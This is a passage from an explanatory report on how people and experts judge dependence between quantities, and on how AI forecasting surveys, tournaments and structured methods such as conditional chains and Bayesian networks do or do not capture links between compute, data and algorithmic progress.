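People can judge how two quantities are related by using observations or a theory of why they should be related. They are often poor at estimating the strength of a relationship from observations. In a 1982 experiment reported in *Informal covariation assessment*, Jennings, Amabile and Ross showed people short lists of number pairs and asked them to rate the strength of each relationship on a 100-point scale. Correlations as high as 0.4 got ratings of only about 10 to 15, and the average rating didn't reach the middle of the scale until the correlation was near 0.85.

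Boyce and colleagues (1988), who describe those results in *Prediction and judgment as indicators of sensitivity to covariation of continuous variables*, suspected that the rating scale was partly to blame. A rating of 15 for a correlation of 0.4 isn't clearly wrong, since such a correlation explains only 16% of the variation. They gave 40 undergraduates three sets of 60 number pairs, described as the commuting distances and work efficiency of employees at three companies. Half the students only observed the pairs. The others also predicted efficiency from distance for the last 30 pairs, and saw the right answer after each prediction. The two quantities varied equally, so the best slope for the predictions equalled the correlation.

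| True correlation | Average rating by observers | Average rating by predictors | Average slope of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 29 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 33 | 42 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 57 | 61 | 0.81 |

The ratings barely differed between the weak and middle relationships, especially among observers, and 15 of the 40 students rated a weaker relationship at least as highly as a stronger one. The slopes were close to the best possible, but individual predictions were noisy. For the middle set, their correlation with the true values was only 0.38, when 0.6 was achievable.

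This is some reason to ask a specialist how she would revise a forecast rather than how strong a link is. But the students had seen 30 complete pairs before predicting anything, and then got immediate feedback. AI forecasters have neither such examples nor immediate feedback, so they have to rely much more on theory.

Theory can help people read data. According to Well and colleagues, Wright and Murphy (1984) found that people judged relationships better when a story gave the numbers a meaning, even when the story led them to expect only a weak relationship. But the story also biased them, as those who expected a strong relationship saw a stronger one.

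Billman, Bornstein and Richards (1992) report in *Effects of Expectancy on Assessing Covariation in Data* that people's prior beliefs affect how they judge the relationship between two variables. Their 48 undergraduates first said whether they thought two variables were positively related, negatively related or unrelated, or that they didn't know. They then read about invented studies with 15 observations each and a correlation of 0.5, 0 or −0.5, and rated the strength and direction of the relationship. Students who expected a positive or negative link rated the data too far in that direction, but they still told positive from negative data, as did those with no opinion. These students' ratings of positive and negative data differed by 34 to 47 points, compared with only 14 points among students who were sure that the variables were unrelated.

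Billman and colleagues suggest that variables people consider unrelated usually come from different domains, and a specialist may see the other inputs as separate domains. An expert on data licensing who thinks chip design is unrelated to her field might discount evidence of a link. The students did notice the data, though. When they had to pick which of two datasets showed the stronger relationship, those who believed there was no link were right 73% of the time, compared with 57% for students with no opinion and 53%, close to chance, for those who expected a link. Believing there was no link seems to have affected the number they wrote down more than what they saw, so asking such a specialist to compare two links may work better than asking her to rate one.

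The students who admitted ignorance gave the best ratings overall, with good discrimination and no bias. But students claimed a view 59% of the time on pairs that the researchers had chosen because people had no firm view of them. A specialist interviewed about AI may find it even harder to say "I don't know", because the analyst invited her as an expert.

### Links that come from a story

A theory can lead people to see a link that isn't in the data, which psychologists call illusory correlation. *Illusory Correlation (2021)* describes experiments by Chapman and Chapman on the Rorschach test, in which patients say what they see in inkblots. Clinicians believed that certain answers were signs of homosexuality. The experimenters gave undergraduates inkblot answers paired with statements about patients, with no true correlation between the two. The undergraduates reported the same false signs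 as the clinicians.

The match between the students and the clinicians matters more for AI forecasting than the error itself. The students had no clinical experience, so the clinicians' belief probably came from an association that anyone might make, and clinical practice had evidently not corrected it. If three AI specialists all say that more chips mean faster algorithmic progress, they may each have evidence for this, or they may all find it plausible without evidence.

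People also answer conditional questions differently when the condition is a plausible cause of the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman (1980) asked whether a girl is more likely to have blue eyes if her mother has them, or a mother if her daughter has them. The two probabilities are equal if blue eyes are equally common in both generations. Werner and colleagues report that 75 participants said they were equal, 69 said the daughter was more likely to have blue eyes given that her mother did, and 21 said the reverse, though the wording may have confused some people. If the result carries over, a forecaster would give a higher probability to fast algorithmic progress given fast compute growth than to fast compute growth given fast algorithmic progress, even where the two should be equal.

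Specialists are particularly prone to confusing a conditional probability with its inverse, because they tend to remember cases from their own field. According to Werner and colleagues, doctors often confuse the chance of a positive test given a disease with the chance of the disease given a positive test. One explanation is that people with the disease come to mind more easily than people with a positive test. An algorithms researcher may similarly recall breakthroughs more easily than years with plentiful compute. Suppose high compute has a 40% chance, a breakthrough has a 10% chance, and 80% of breakthroughs come with high compute. The chance of both is then 8%, so the chance of a breakthrough given high compute is 20%. A researcher who remembered that most breakthroughs came with high compute might put it at 80%.

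### Counting the same evidence twice

Outside her own field, a specialist relies on what other people write, and many of those writers draw on the same few estimates. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people allow for such overlap. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated an unknown number from four messages and were paid more for accuracy. In one condition, the messages were independent signals from four computers, A to D. In the other, participants saw computer A's signal and three averages, each of A's signal and one other computer's. Participants knew exactly how the messages were produced and had to answer control questions about this before starting.

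In one task the four signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Participants in the second condition saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover the original signals by simple arithmetic, but anyone who just averaged the messages would count A's signal too often and answer 9.88. The median answer was 9.1, compared with 8 among people who saw the independent signals.

In nine of the ten tasks, participants given overlapping messages answered significantly differently from those given independent ones. Enke and Zimmermann's appendix scores answers on a scale where 0 means full correction for the overlap and 1 means none. The median participant scored 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 with independent ones. Most people scored close to 0 or 1. Tripling the payments made participants spend longer on the tasks but didn't improve their answers, so laziness is an unlikely explanation.

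The neglect essentially disappeared when there were only two computers and one average. It also shrank greatly when participants worked with both kinds of message, which drew their attention to the difference. They were able to do the arithmetic, and their main mistake was not noticing that they needed to.

This experiment concerns overlap between sources of information, not dependence between compute, data and algorithms, and people who neglect the overlap may still account for the dependence. But overlapping sources can make a specialist far too sure of what she believes about other inputs. If a chip analyst has read three articles on algorithmic progress that all rely on one estimate from Epoch AI, she has roughly one piece of evidence. Her sources are also much harder to untangle than the experiment's four labelled computers. An interviewer can apply the experiment's remedy by asking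 her to trace each belief back to its original source before she gives a probability.

### Do specialists know mechanisms or repeat a shared story?

The best argument for asking specialists is that they know how one input affects another. An algorithms researcher may know which experiments need a large cluster and which fit on a few chips. An analyst could not learn this from correlations in past data. Because the historical record is so short, such detailed knowledge may be the best evidence available about what happens when compute growth changes.

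The study by Andre and colleagues gives this argument some support. Experts and households differed greatly in their average beliefs, and the experts' predictions were mostly similar in size to those of standard economic models and statistical estimates. But agreement with a standard model doesn't prove that a prediction is accurate. How shocks spread through an economy is also a central subject of economists' training, while a chip specialist has no comparable training in how chips affect algorithmic research.

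The inkblot experiments point the other way, since the clinicians made the same mistake as the students about a matter in their own profession. In the air-pollution experiment, too, people's skill at judging single quantities predicted little about their skill at judging dependence. None of these studies asked experts about a neighbouring field and compared their answers with those of generalists. AI forecasting tournaments come closer, because they put the same questions to AI experts and to generalists with good forecasting records.

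Specialists may fill gaps in their knowledge with whichever story is easiest to imagine. In one experiment that Werner and colleagues cite, people were told that a substance occurred in bananas or in mice, and judged how convincingly this implied that monkeys contained it too. Participants found the argument from bananas more convincing, presumably because monkeys eat bananas, even though mice are much more like monkeys. "Researchers need chips, so more chips bring better algorithms" is a similarly easy story to imagine. It is probably true, but it leaves out investment, hiring and competition for chips within a company, any of which could make the correlation between compute and algorithmic progress stronger or weaker than the story suggests.

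An analyst can partly tell the two kinds of answer apart by changing the reason for the condition. A researcher who understands the mechanism should answer differently for an export ban, weak demand and a pause on large training runs, and should be able to say which experiments each would stop. If she gives the same answer for all three and can't explain why, she is probably repeating the general story, and the analyst has learned little from her about the link.

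## What have AI forecasters been asked about the links?

Researchers have surveyed AI experts many times, but usually about one date or quantity at a time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which 296 machine-learning researchers forecast when AI would reach human level and when it would pass milestones such as writing a bestselling novel. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. Their answers are marginal distributions, so we can't tell whether a researcher who saw one milestone arrive early would expect the others sooner too. A few other exercises come closer to asking how compute, data and algorithms are linked.

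### How much each input mattered in the past

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its methods *FAQ*. For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it contacted about 4,271 authors from two leading conferences and received 738 responses. It put five questions about the causes of past progress to random subsets of the respondents. Each question described a past with less of one input and ended with "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?"

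| Imagined change | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |
| Half as much research funding | 35% |
| Half as much work on the size and availability of training datasets | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |

Hardware ranks highest partly because respondents were asked to imagine a larger cut to it than to funding. If hardware prices fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold, a given budget buys a quarter as much computing power, whereas the funding question only halves the budget. If each halving of computing power reduces progress by the same number of percentage points, the 60% loss from a fourfold cut implies a 30% loss from a twofold cut. That is slightly less than the 35% loss from halving funding, which also pays for staff.

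AI Impacts asked about the same five inputs in 2023, in a survey of 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that hardware costs again had the largest estimated effect. Algorithms fell from joint second place to the bottom of the list, alongside researcher effort. Answers varied widely for every input. More people than expected answered 0%, meaning halving the input would have made no difference, or 100%, meaning it would have stopped progress. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question.

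The 2024 survey came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, covers the survey's results on timelines, risks and the preferred pace of progress but mentions no questions about inputs, so it is unclear whether AI Impacts repeated those questions.

Judging by the 2022 medians, respondents may have thought that the inputs work together. If AI progress were a weighted sum of progress in hardware, data and algorithms, halving all three would halve AI progress, so the losses from halving each one alone would add up to 50%. The median losses add up to 160%. If the slowest input determined the rate of AI progress, halving any one input would reduce that rate by 50%, and the losses would add up to 150%.

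Respondents may therefore believe that each input is of little use without the others. But the question leaves open whether the other inputs stay the same, so respondents may instead have assumed that more expensive hardware would have slowed algorithmic research. They may also have misread the question.

### Why a sensitivity is not a correlation

All five questions are about how an input affects AI capabilities, not how the inputs affect one another. Two researchers could both answer 60% for hardware and 50% for algorithms even if one thinks investment drives both inputs and the other thinks they grow independently.

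A sensitivity doesn't even determine the correlation between an input and capabilities, because that also depends on how uncertain the forecaster is about each. Suppose two forecasters agree that every extra OOM of computing power per dollar adds one point to a capability index, and that everything else affecting the index has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If their uncertainty about computing power per dollar has a standard deviation of 0.1 OOMs for one and 0.5 OOMs for the other, its correlation with the index is 0.20 for the first forecaster and 0.71 for the second.

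AI Impacts could have learned more about dependence by asking how much less *algorithmic* progress there would have been if hardware had been more expensive. The answers would give an estimate of how much algorithmic progress changes with compute, though respondents would still need to know why hardware was more expensive.

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, has a similar limitation. TechSpot reports that 76% of its 475 respondents thought adding more computing power and data to current AI models was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most of that 76% presumably think AGI also needs new algorithms, but they could still disagree about whether more compute would help researchers find those algorithms.

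### Tournament forecasts of the separate inputs

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, asked directly about several inputs to AI timeline models. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 89 experts on AI and other sources of existential risk. Three of its questions are relevant here:

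- What will be the lowest price of a billion operations per second on a widely used processor?
- How much will developers spend on compute in the largest AI experiment?
- By what factor will training efficiency on ImageNet, an image-classification test, have improved over AlexNet, a model from 2012?

The first two questions covered 2024, 2030 and 2050, and the third covered 2024 and 2030. Forecasters gave five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th, for spending and efficiency, so the tournament produced quite detailed marginal distributions. Forecasters were not asked how they would revise one answer after learning another.

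*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the superforecasters' medians with the values in Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model.

| Input | Superforecasters | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $35 million (2024) | $1 billion (2025) |
| Time for spending on that run to double | 8.4 years | 2.5 years |
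| Time for the price of compute to halve | 4.1 years | 2.5 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 1.6 years | 2 to 3.5 years |

The comparison is rough. Cotra's figures for the price of compute include gains specific to machine learning, which the tournament question left out. The efficiency question covered only image classification, where Cotra expects improvement to be easier than for transformative AI.

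Still, the difference in spending is very large. The superforecasters' forecasts of spending growth and falling prices together imply that training compute grows by about 0.11 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.24 for Cotra. Epoch AI has measured growth of about 0.70 orders of magnitude a year since 2020.

Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question. In a companion post on the Direct Approach model, Hadshar puts the number of experts at 14 to 19, of whom five to seven specialised in AI. The expert results are therefore mostly the views of people who study other risks, or existential risk in general, and are weak evidence of how specialists in compute or algorithms would answer.

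### What the models did with the forecasts

The two posts put the tournament forecasts into the models and kept the models' own assumptions for everything else, including how much compute transformative AI requires. The biological anchors model then gives the chance that developers can afford that much compute, while the Direct Approach gives the chance that transformative AI has arrived.

| Model and source of inputs | Median year | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
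|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, Cotra | about 2050 | 46% | 78% |
| Biological anchors, superforecasters | about 2090 | 20% | 60% |
| Direct Approach, Epoch AI | 2036 | 70% | 80% |
| Direct Approach, superforecasters | 2065 | 38% | 66% |
| Direct Approach, experts | 2052 | 49% | 74% |

The Direct Approach figures come from the 2023 version, which was current when Hadshar wrote. In both models, spending growth made the most difference.

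These results add no information about dependence, because the rule for combining the inputs comes from the models. However, the range around the results does rest on an assumption about dependence. Hadshar also ran the biological anchors model with the most aggressive inputs and with the most conservative ones, taken from the ends of a 90% confidence interval for each median. The chance by 2050 was 32% with the aggressive inputs and 7% with the conservative ones.

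The range from 7% to 32% can be read as a 90% range for the result only if the errors in the inputs rise and fall together. If three inputs matter equally and have independent, normally distributed errors, setting each to its 95th percentile puts their total at about its 99.8th percentile.

### Stated timelines and implied timelines

In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070. The same group's inputs imply about 35% in the biological anchors model and 53% in the Direct Approach. For experts, the stated chance was 16% and the Direct Approach gave 65%. (The caveats in the companion post give 35% and 46% for the Direct Approach, but its main table has 53% and 65%, and a rerun limited to people who took the final survey gave almost the same results as the table.)

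Even if the forecasters believed in a dependence between the inputs that the models leave out, this could hardly explain such a large gap. If growth in effective compute and the requirement for transformative AI are both normally distributed in orders of magnitude, expected growth falls short of the expected requirement by 0.39 standard deviations of their difference at a 35% chance, and by 1.78 at a 3.75% chance.

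With the same averages, the standard deviation would have to shrink by 78%. A negative correlation between compute and algorithmic efficiency would reduce the uncertainty about growth, but not about the requirement. For the correlation to shrink the standard deviation that much, the requirement would have to account for less than 5% of the total variance, but it accounts for far more in the biological anchors model.

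The forecasters also gave their medians for each input directly. For example, if they thought slow spending would hold back algorithmic progress, they could already have lowered their forecasts of algorithmic efficiency.

The superforecasters more likely rejected other parts of the models. The final survey counted transformative AI as having arrived in the first year that world output exceeded 115% of its previous peak. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI with a comparably profound effect, and the superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. They therefore seem to have doubted both that enough compute would produce AGI and that AGI would produce such fast growth.

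A forecaster who accepted the 35% chance of affordable compute would need to put the chance of transformative AI, given that compute, at about 11% or less. That belief is about how economic effects depend on compute, not how compute and algorithms depend on each other.

Some of the gap may also be noise. In the same survey, superforecasters gave a median 3% chance of growth above 15% in some year by 2100, but 3.75% by 2070. Experts gave 10% and 16%. If the same people answered both questions coherently, the median for the later date could not be lower.

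### Links in the forecasters' reasons

The teams in the tournament also wrote down the arguments behind their forecasts. Hadshar collected these arguments by question, and several describe links between inputs.

| Argument from the teams | Link it implies |
|---|---|
| As compute limits the growth of models, efficiency becomes more important | Scarce compute speeds up algorithmic progress |
| Developers have concentrated on very large models instead of efficiency | More effort on scale slows algorithmic progress |
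| Better algorithms and cheaper chips offset the growth of models | Better algorithms reduce spending on compute |
| A shortage of data will lead to smaller models | Less data means less training compute |
| As AI creates more value, developers will spend more on it | Better AI raises spending on compute |

The first three arguments imply a negative correlation and the last two a positive one, so the teams were not all arguing that more chips bring better algorithms. But each argument supported a forecast of one quantity, and nobody asked the teams how strong the links were or which would outweigh the others.

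### How the forecasts turned out

The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had already cost about $50 million to train in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed, although this was not public at the time. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of computing power per dollar was also above the 90% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median forecast.

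The longer-term forecasts of growth in spending and hardware cannot be scored yet, because they cover 2024 to 2050, but so far they look far too low. Epoch AI reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, spending grows as much in one year as the superforecasters expected it to grow in about 15. Their forecast for algorithms also looks slow. They expected the compute needed for image classification to halve every 1.6 years, but Epoch AI, in an estimate published just after the tournament, found from past data that it halved every 0.75 years.

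Errors in the same direction could mean that a common cause, such as investment, was stronger than the forecasters expected. An analyst who combined their forecasts as if the errors were independent would then be overconfident. But if over- and underestimates were equally likely and independent, three errors would all be in the same direction a quarter of the time, so one tournament is weak evidence that the errors are correlated.

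### METR's conditional forecasts

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked conditional questions in a small pilot. Eight people with experience in AI forecasting or research, whom METR calls experts, and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up threefold. For the main question, this meant that effective compute would grow in some two-year period before 2029 by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

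Forecasters answered this unconditionally, then again on the assumption that AI systems had reached various levels of research ability.

| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters' probability more than doubled, from 8% to 18%, when they were asked to assume the condition was met. If one person gave both answers, they would be consistent only if she thought the condition had at most a 44% chance of being met. With a higher chance, the cases where it is met would alone bring her overall probability above 8%.

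The experts' median barely moved under the condition, but some of them may still have revised their answers a lot. If the three highest of the eight answers had doubled, the median would have been the same.

Forecasters also learn little from a condition they already expect to be met. Both the experts and the superforecasters thought it would be uninformative if AI beat humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected this by 2027. By contrast, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

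These answers relate AI's research ability to the growth of effective compute. They are evidence about how better AI speeds up research, and only indirectly about how training compute and algorithms depend on each other.

METR also asked about the components of effective compute separately. Both groups considered a large acceleration in physical compute unlikely and thought post-training enhancements, improvements made after the main training run, were most likely to accelerate. Suppose effective compute normally grows by 1.18 OOMs a year, as in the earlier example, with 0.70 from compute and 0.48 from algorithms. Six years of growth is then 7.1 OOMs. For that growth to happen in two years while physical compute adds its usual 1.4 OOMs, algorithms have to add 5.7, almost six times their normal amount. A forecaster who doesn't expect compute to speed up is therefore mostly forecasting algorithmic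 progress when she answers the main question.

Asking about both a total and its parts can reveal a correlation, provided forecasters give full distributions. Rearranging the earlier formula for the variance of a sum gives

ρ = [Var(X + Y) − Var(X) − Var(Y)] / [2 × sd(X) × sd(Y)]

If a forecaster gives standard deviations of 0.8 orders of magnitude for compute growth, 0.6 for efficiency growth and 1.22 for their total, the implied correlation between the two kinds of growth is 0.5. If the forecaster gives 1.1 for the total instead, the correlation drops to 0.22, so small errors in the answers can change it a lot. METR's pilot asked for the probability of passing a threshold, and a single probability for each quantity is not enough to work out the three standard deviations.

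The experts and superforecasters in the pilot also agreed on the strength of a link but not on the probabilities. The experts' median was over 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5% for each. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, so they remained far apart.

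Respondents also interpreted the condition differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. METR calls the results suggestive at most, because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since put questions about AI research to a much larger group. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on the fourth wave, from November and December 2025, which was designed to study whether AI-driven research could lead to an explosion of capabilities.

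However, each forecast it highlights is for a separate quantity. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The median expert also expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to rise from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, compared with 86 for superforecasters. The two groups usually gave similar forecasts, and where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress.

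Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the programming problems, matching the median expert's forecast for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute says that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. The tournament's forecasters similarly underestimated spending.

The panellists' written reasons again contain more about dependence than their numbers do. Some attributed the rapid construction of data centres to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues greatly. A panellist from either group could forecast 92 gigawatts. But one who believes in a bubble might expect construction to slow even if AI keeps improving, while one who expects revenue from agents should expect capacity and AI capabilities to rise or stall together.

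An analyst could check whether panellists who forecast high data-centre capacity also forecast high programming scores. This would show which opinions tend to go together, but not how any one panellist would revise a forecast. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. If that split holds for two questions, and each expert's average forecasts on them have a correlation of 0.6 across the panel, the correlation in the pooled distribution could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8, depending on how each expert believes the two outcomes are related.

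The panel also asks about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress in general. Experts estimate what percentage of panellists will choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that the institute reports these percentages as probabilities. The objection seems right, because a forecaster who answers 20% for the rapid scenario may be certain that a fifth of the panel will choose it, or may think there is a 20% chance that everyone will. The answers therefore don't give the probability of a whole scenario, which could indicate something about which developments an expert expects together.

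The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, covered timelines again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes questions about when a rapid-progress scenario might occur and how AI will affect the United States over 20 years. These questions are also about outcomes rather than how compute, data and algorithmic progress depend on one another.

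### Asking for the link itself

Researchers' views on the feedback from AI to AI research may depend on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Those in academia were more sceptical of explosive growth. This matters for the AI Impacts surveys because they probably underrepresent people at the leading companies, as Portfolio notes of the 2024 round. Those people are also the most likely to have seen how a shortage of compute affects algorithmic research.

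Forecasters can also be uncertain about the strength of a link. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives AGI a 50% chance by 2034. One reason it gives for a possible later date is that compute could become scarce around 2028 and algorithmic progress might turn out to depend on compute more than the blogger expected. A single correlation would average over this uncertainty. An analyst could instead ask him how likely a strong link is, then ask for his forecast with a strong link and with a weak one.

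In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how timelines would change with different levels of investment. They argue that a government that is told an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether its own actions would change that chance.

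A forecasting platform could apply this to the inputs by asking the earlier question about medians twice, once supposing that training compute in 2030 is above its median forecast and once supposing it is below. The two probabilities that algorithmic efficiency exceeds its own median must average 50%, so if the answers were 65% and 45%, at least one of them or the original median would be wrong. The same forecasters would need to answer both questions, because otherwise a difference between two groups of forecasters could look like dependence.

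## Do structured decompositions capture the links?

An analyst can split a joint forecast into smaller questions and recombine the answers by a stated rule, instead of asking a forecaster for a correlation. To capture how compute, data and algorithmic efficiency depend on one another, the decomposition has to represent those links through conditions attached to the questions, a diagram, a shared cause or a model's equations. Any link it omits will be missing from the forecast, however well people answer the questions.

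### A chain of conditional questions

A chain uses a rule that holds for any joint distribution:

P(all three high) = P(compute high) × P(data high given compute high) × P(efficiency high given both)

The analyst picks an order, asks about the first input, and then asks about each later input under every combination of the earlier ones. Suppose "high" means above the forecaster's own median for 2030, so compute has a 50% chance of being high. She gives data an 80% chance of being high if compute is high and 20% if it is low. Her answers about efficiency might then be:

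| Compute | Data | Chance of this combination | Chance that efficiency is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 40% | 75% |
| High | Low | 10% | 60% |
| Low | High | 10% | 40% |
| Low | Low | 40% | 25% |

The chance that all three are high is 40% × 75%, or 30%, compared with 12.5% if they were independent. The answers also imply how each pair is linked. For example, efficiency has a 72% chance of being high when compute is high.

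The chain needs seven judgements when each input is split at its median. Each input then has a 50% chance of exceeding its median, so only four of the seven judgements are free, and the analyst can use the other three to check that the answers are consistent. With three levels for each input, the chain needs 26 judgements, as many as the full joint distribution.

A complete chain requires no assumptions about how the inputs are linked. However, many chains cover only the branch in which every step succeeds. Three judgements are enough to calculate the 30% for that branch, but they leave out what happens to efficiency when compute is plentiful and data is scarce.

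Later questions in a chain also carry more conditions, and a split at the medians provides little information about extreme outcomes. *Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (2018) describes a method that avoids both problems. Experts never have to consider more than one condition at a time. The analyst starts with coarse questions about two quantities, then asks finer ones where detail matters. Before each question, the analyst calculates the lowest and highest answers consistent with the earlier ones. Where the expert has given no answer, the method fills in the distribution closest to independence. The paper works with two quantities, but assessing three pairs this way is enough to model three inputs if the analyst makes some simplifying assumptions.

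Filling gaps this way is cautious, but it can greatly change the probabilities of extreme outcomes. For example, the earlier forecaster gave efficiency a 70% chance of exceeding its median when compute exceeds its own. If the analyst elicits nothing more, the chance that efficiency passes its 90th percentile when compute passes its own is 14%, compared with 38% under a normal copula.

### When long chains mislead

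In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of surviving each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which he went on to win. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. People who break an event into many steps tend to give each step a middling probability, and they don't raise the probabilities of later steps enough to account for the earlier steps having succeeded.

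One surprising result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but a simple example shows how large the error could be. Suppose investment in AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each of six steps has a 90% chance of success if it is strong and 10% if it is weak. Taken alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. The correct chance that all six succeed is 27%, because success at the first step makes strong investment likely, which raises the second step's chance to 82% and the third's to 89%. A forecaster who moved only half as far from 50% as she should at each step would get 8%.

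A defender of chains can reply that the multiplication is correct and only the inputs are wrong. The error is also smaller in short chains. With three steps, the same half-sized updates give 23% instead of the correct 36.5%. An analyst can ask for the chain again in reverse order, starting with efficiency, to see whether the total changes.

A single overall judgement is not a reliable standard for checking a decomposition, because people tend to overestimate joint probabilities. If the probabilities in a forecaster's chain multiply to a much lower figure than her overall estimate, she should recheck both.

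### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram whose nodes are uncertain quantities. Each node's "parents" are the nodes with arrows pointing to it, and the joint distribution is the product of every node's distribution given its parents. If no arrow joins two nodes, the network treats them as independent once we know the parents of the later one.

For the three AI inputs, an analyst might add investment as a fourth node and draw arrows from investment to compute and efficiency, and from compute to data and efficiency. If each node is either high or low, the forecaster gives one probability for investment, two for compute, two for data and four for efficiency. That is nine judgements, compared with 15 for a full joint distribution of the four quantities. With three levels per node, the totals rise to 32 and 80. In principle, each specialist could fill in only the probabilities for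 her own input.

The network needs fewer judgements only because it leaves out arrows. It has no arrow from data to efficiency, so once compute and investment are known, learning that developers had much better datasets than expected could not raise the forecast of efficiency. That would be a bad omission if most algorithmic progress is really better data. A Bayesian network also can't contain loops, such as better algorithms bringing in revenue that pays for more compute, which then improves algorithms. To represent a loop, the analyst has to add nodes for different years, with efficiency in 2027 affecting compute in 2029, and that requires more judgements.

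A network can also handle continuous quantities instead of the crude categories of high and low. In *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024) put a copula on each arrow. When a node has two parents, the second copula describes the node's remaining link to the second parent after allowing for the first. The analyst can choose each copula freely without making the whole model incoherent. The network above would then need four marginal distributions and at least four judgements about dependence.

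Forecasters may disagree about which variables depend on which, as well as about the probabilities. The forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests putting one's own probabilities into another person's decomposition and seeing what forecast results. If two AI forecasters use the same network and still disagree, their probabilities must differ. If they then agree, their earlier disagreement probably came from using different structures.

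### A trial with conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has applied a simplified form of Bayesian network to AI risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The interviewees needed about ten minutes to learn the basics of the method. They then named events that would greatly change their estimates, and the researchers turned these into 75 forecasting questions.

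Eight superforecasters gave quick answers to all 75 questions. They spent longer on a shortlist, estimating how likely each event was and how high the risk of extinction would be if it happened. The researchers scored each question by how much the forecaster expected the answer to change her estimate of the risk, so an event had to be reasonably likely and informative to score well.

Nine of 13 questions from the interviews scored higher than all ten popular questions from forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). A single forecaster could affect these scores a lot. The top question for 2030 was about AI systems cutting many people off from their money, the vote or the internet. It ranked first mostly because of one forecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but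 would have raised their estimate of extinction risk a hundredfold if it happened.

These questions linked each event to extinction but not to the other events, so McCaslin and colleagues could not build a full tree from them. They asked seven of the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four yes-or-no events. Each person gave the probability of every combination and the risk of extinction if it occurred. Even with only four events, each person had to make 31 separate judgements, because the probabilities had to total 100% and the last one followed from the other 15.

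The average risk in this exercise was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey. Two people raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers could not tell whether this was because of events in the months between the surveys or because the forecasters had thought through the combinations.

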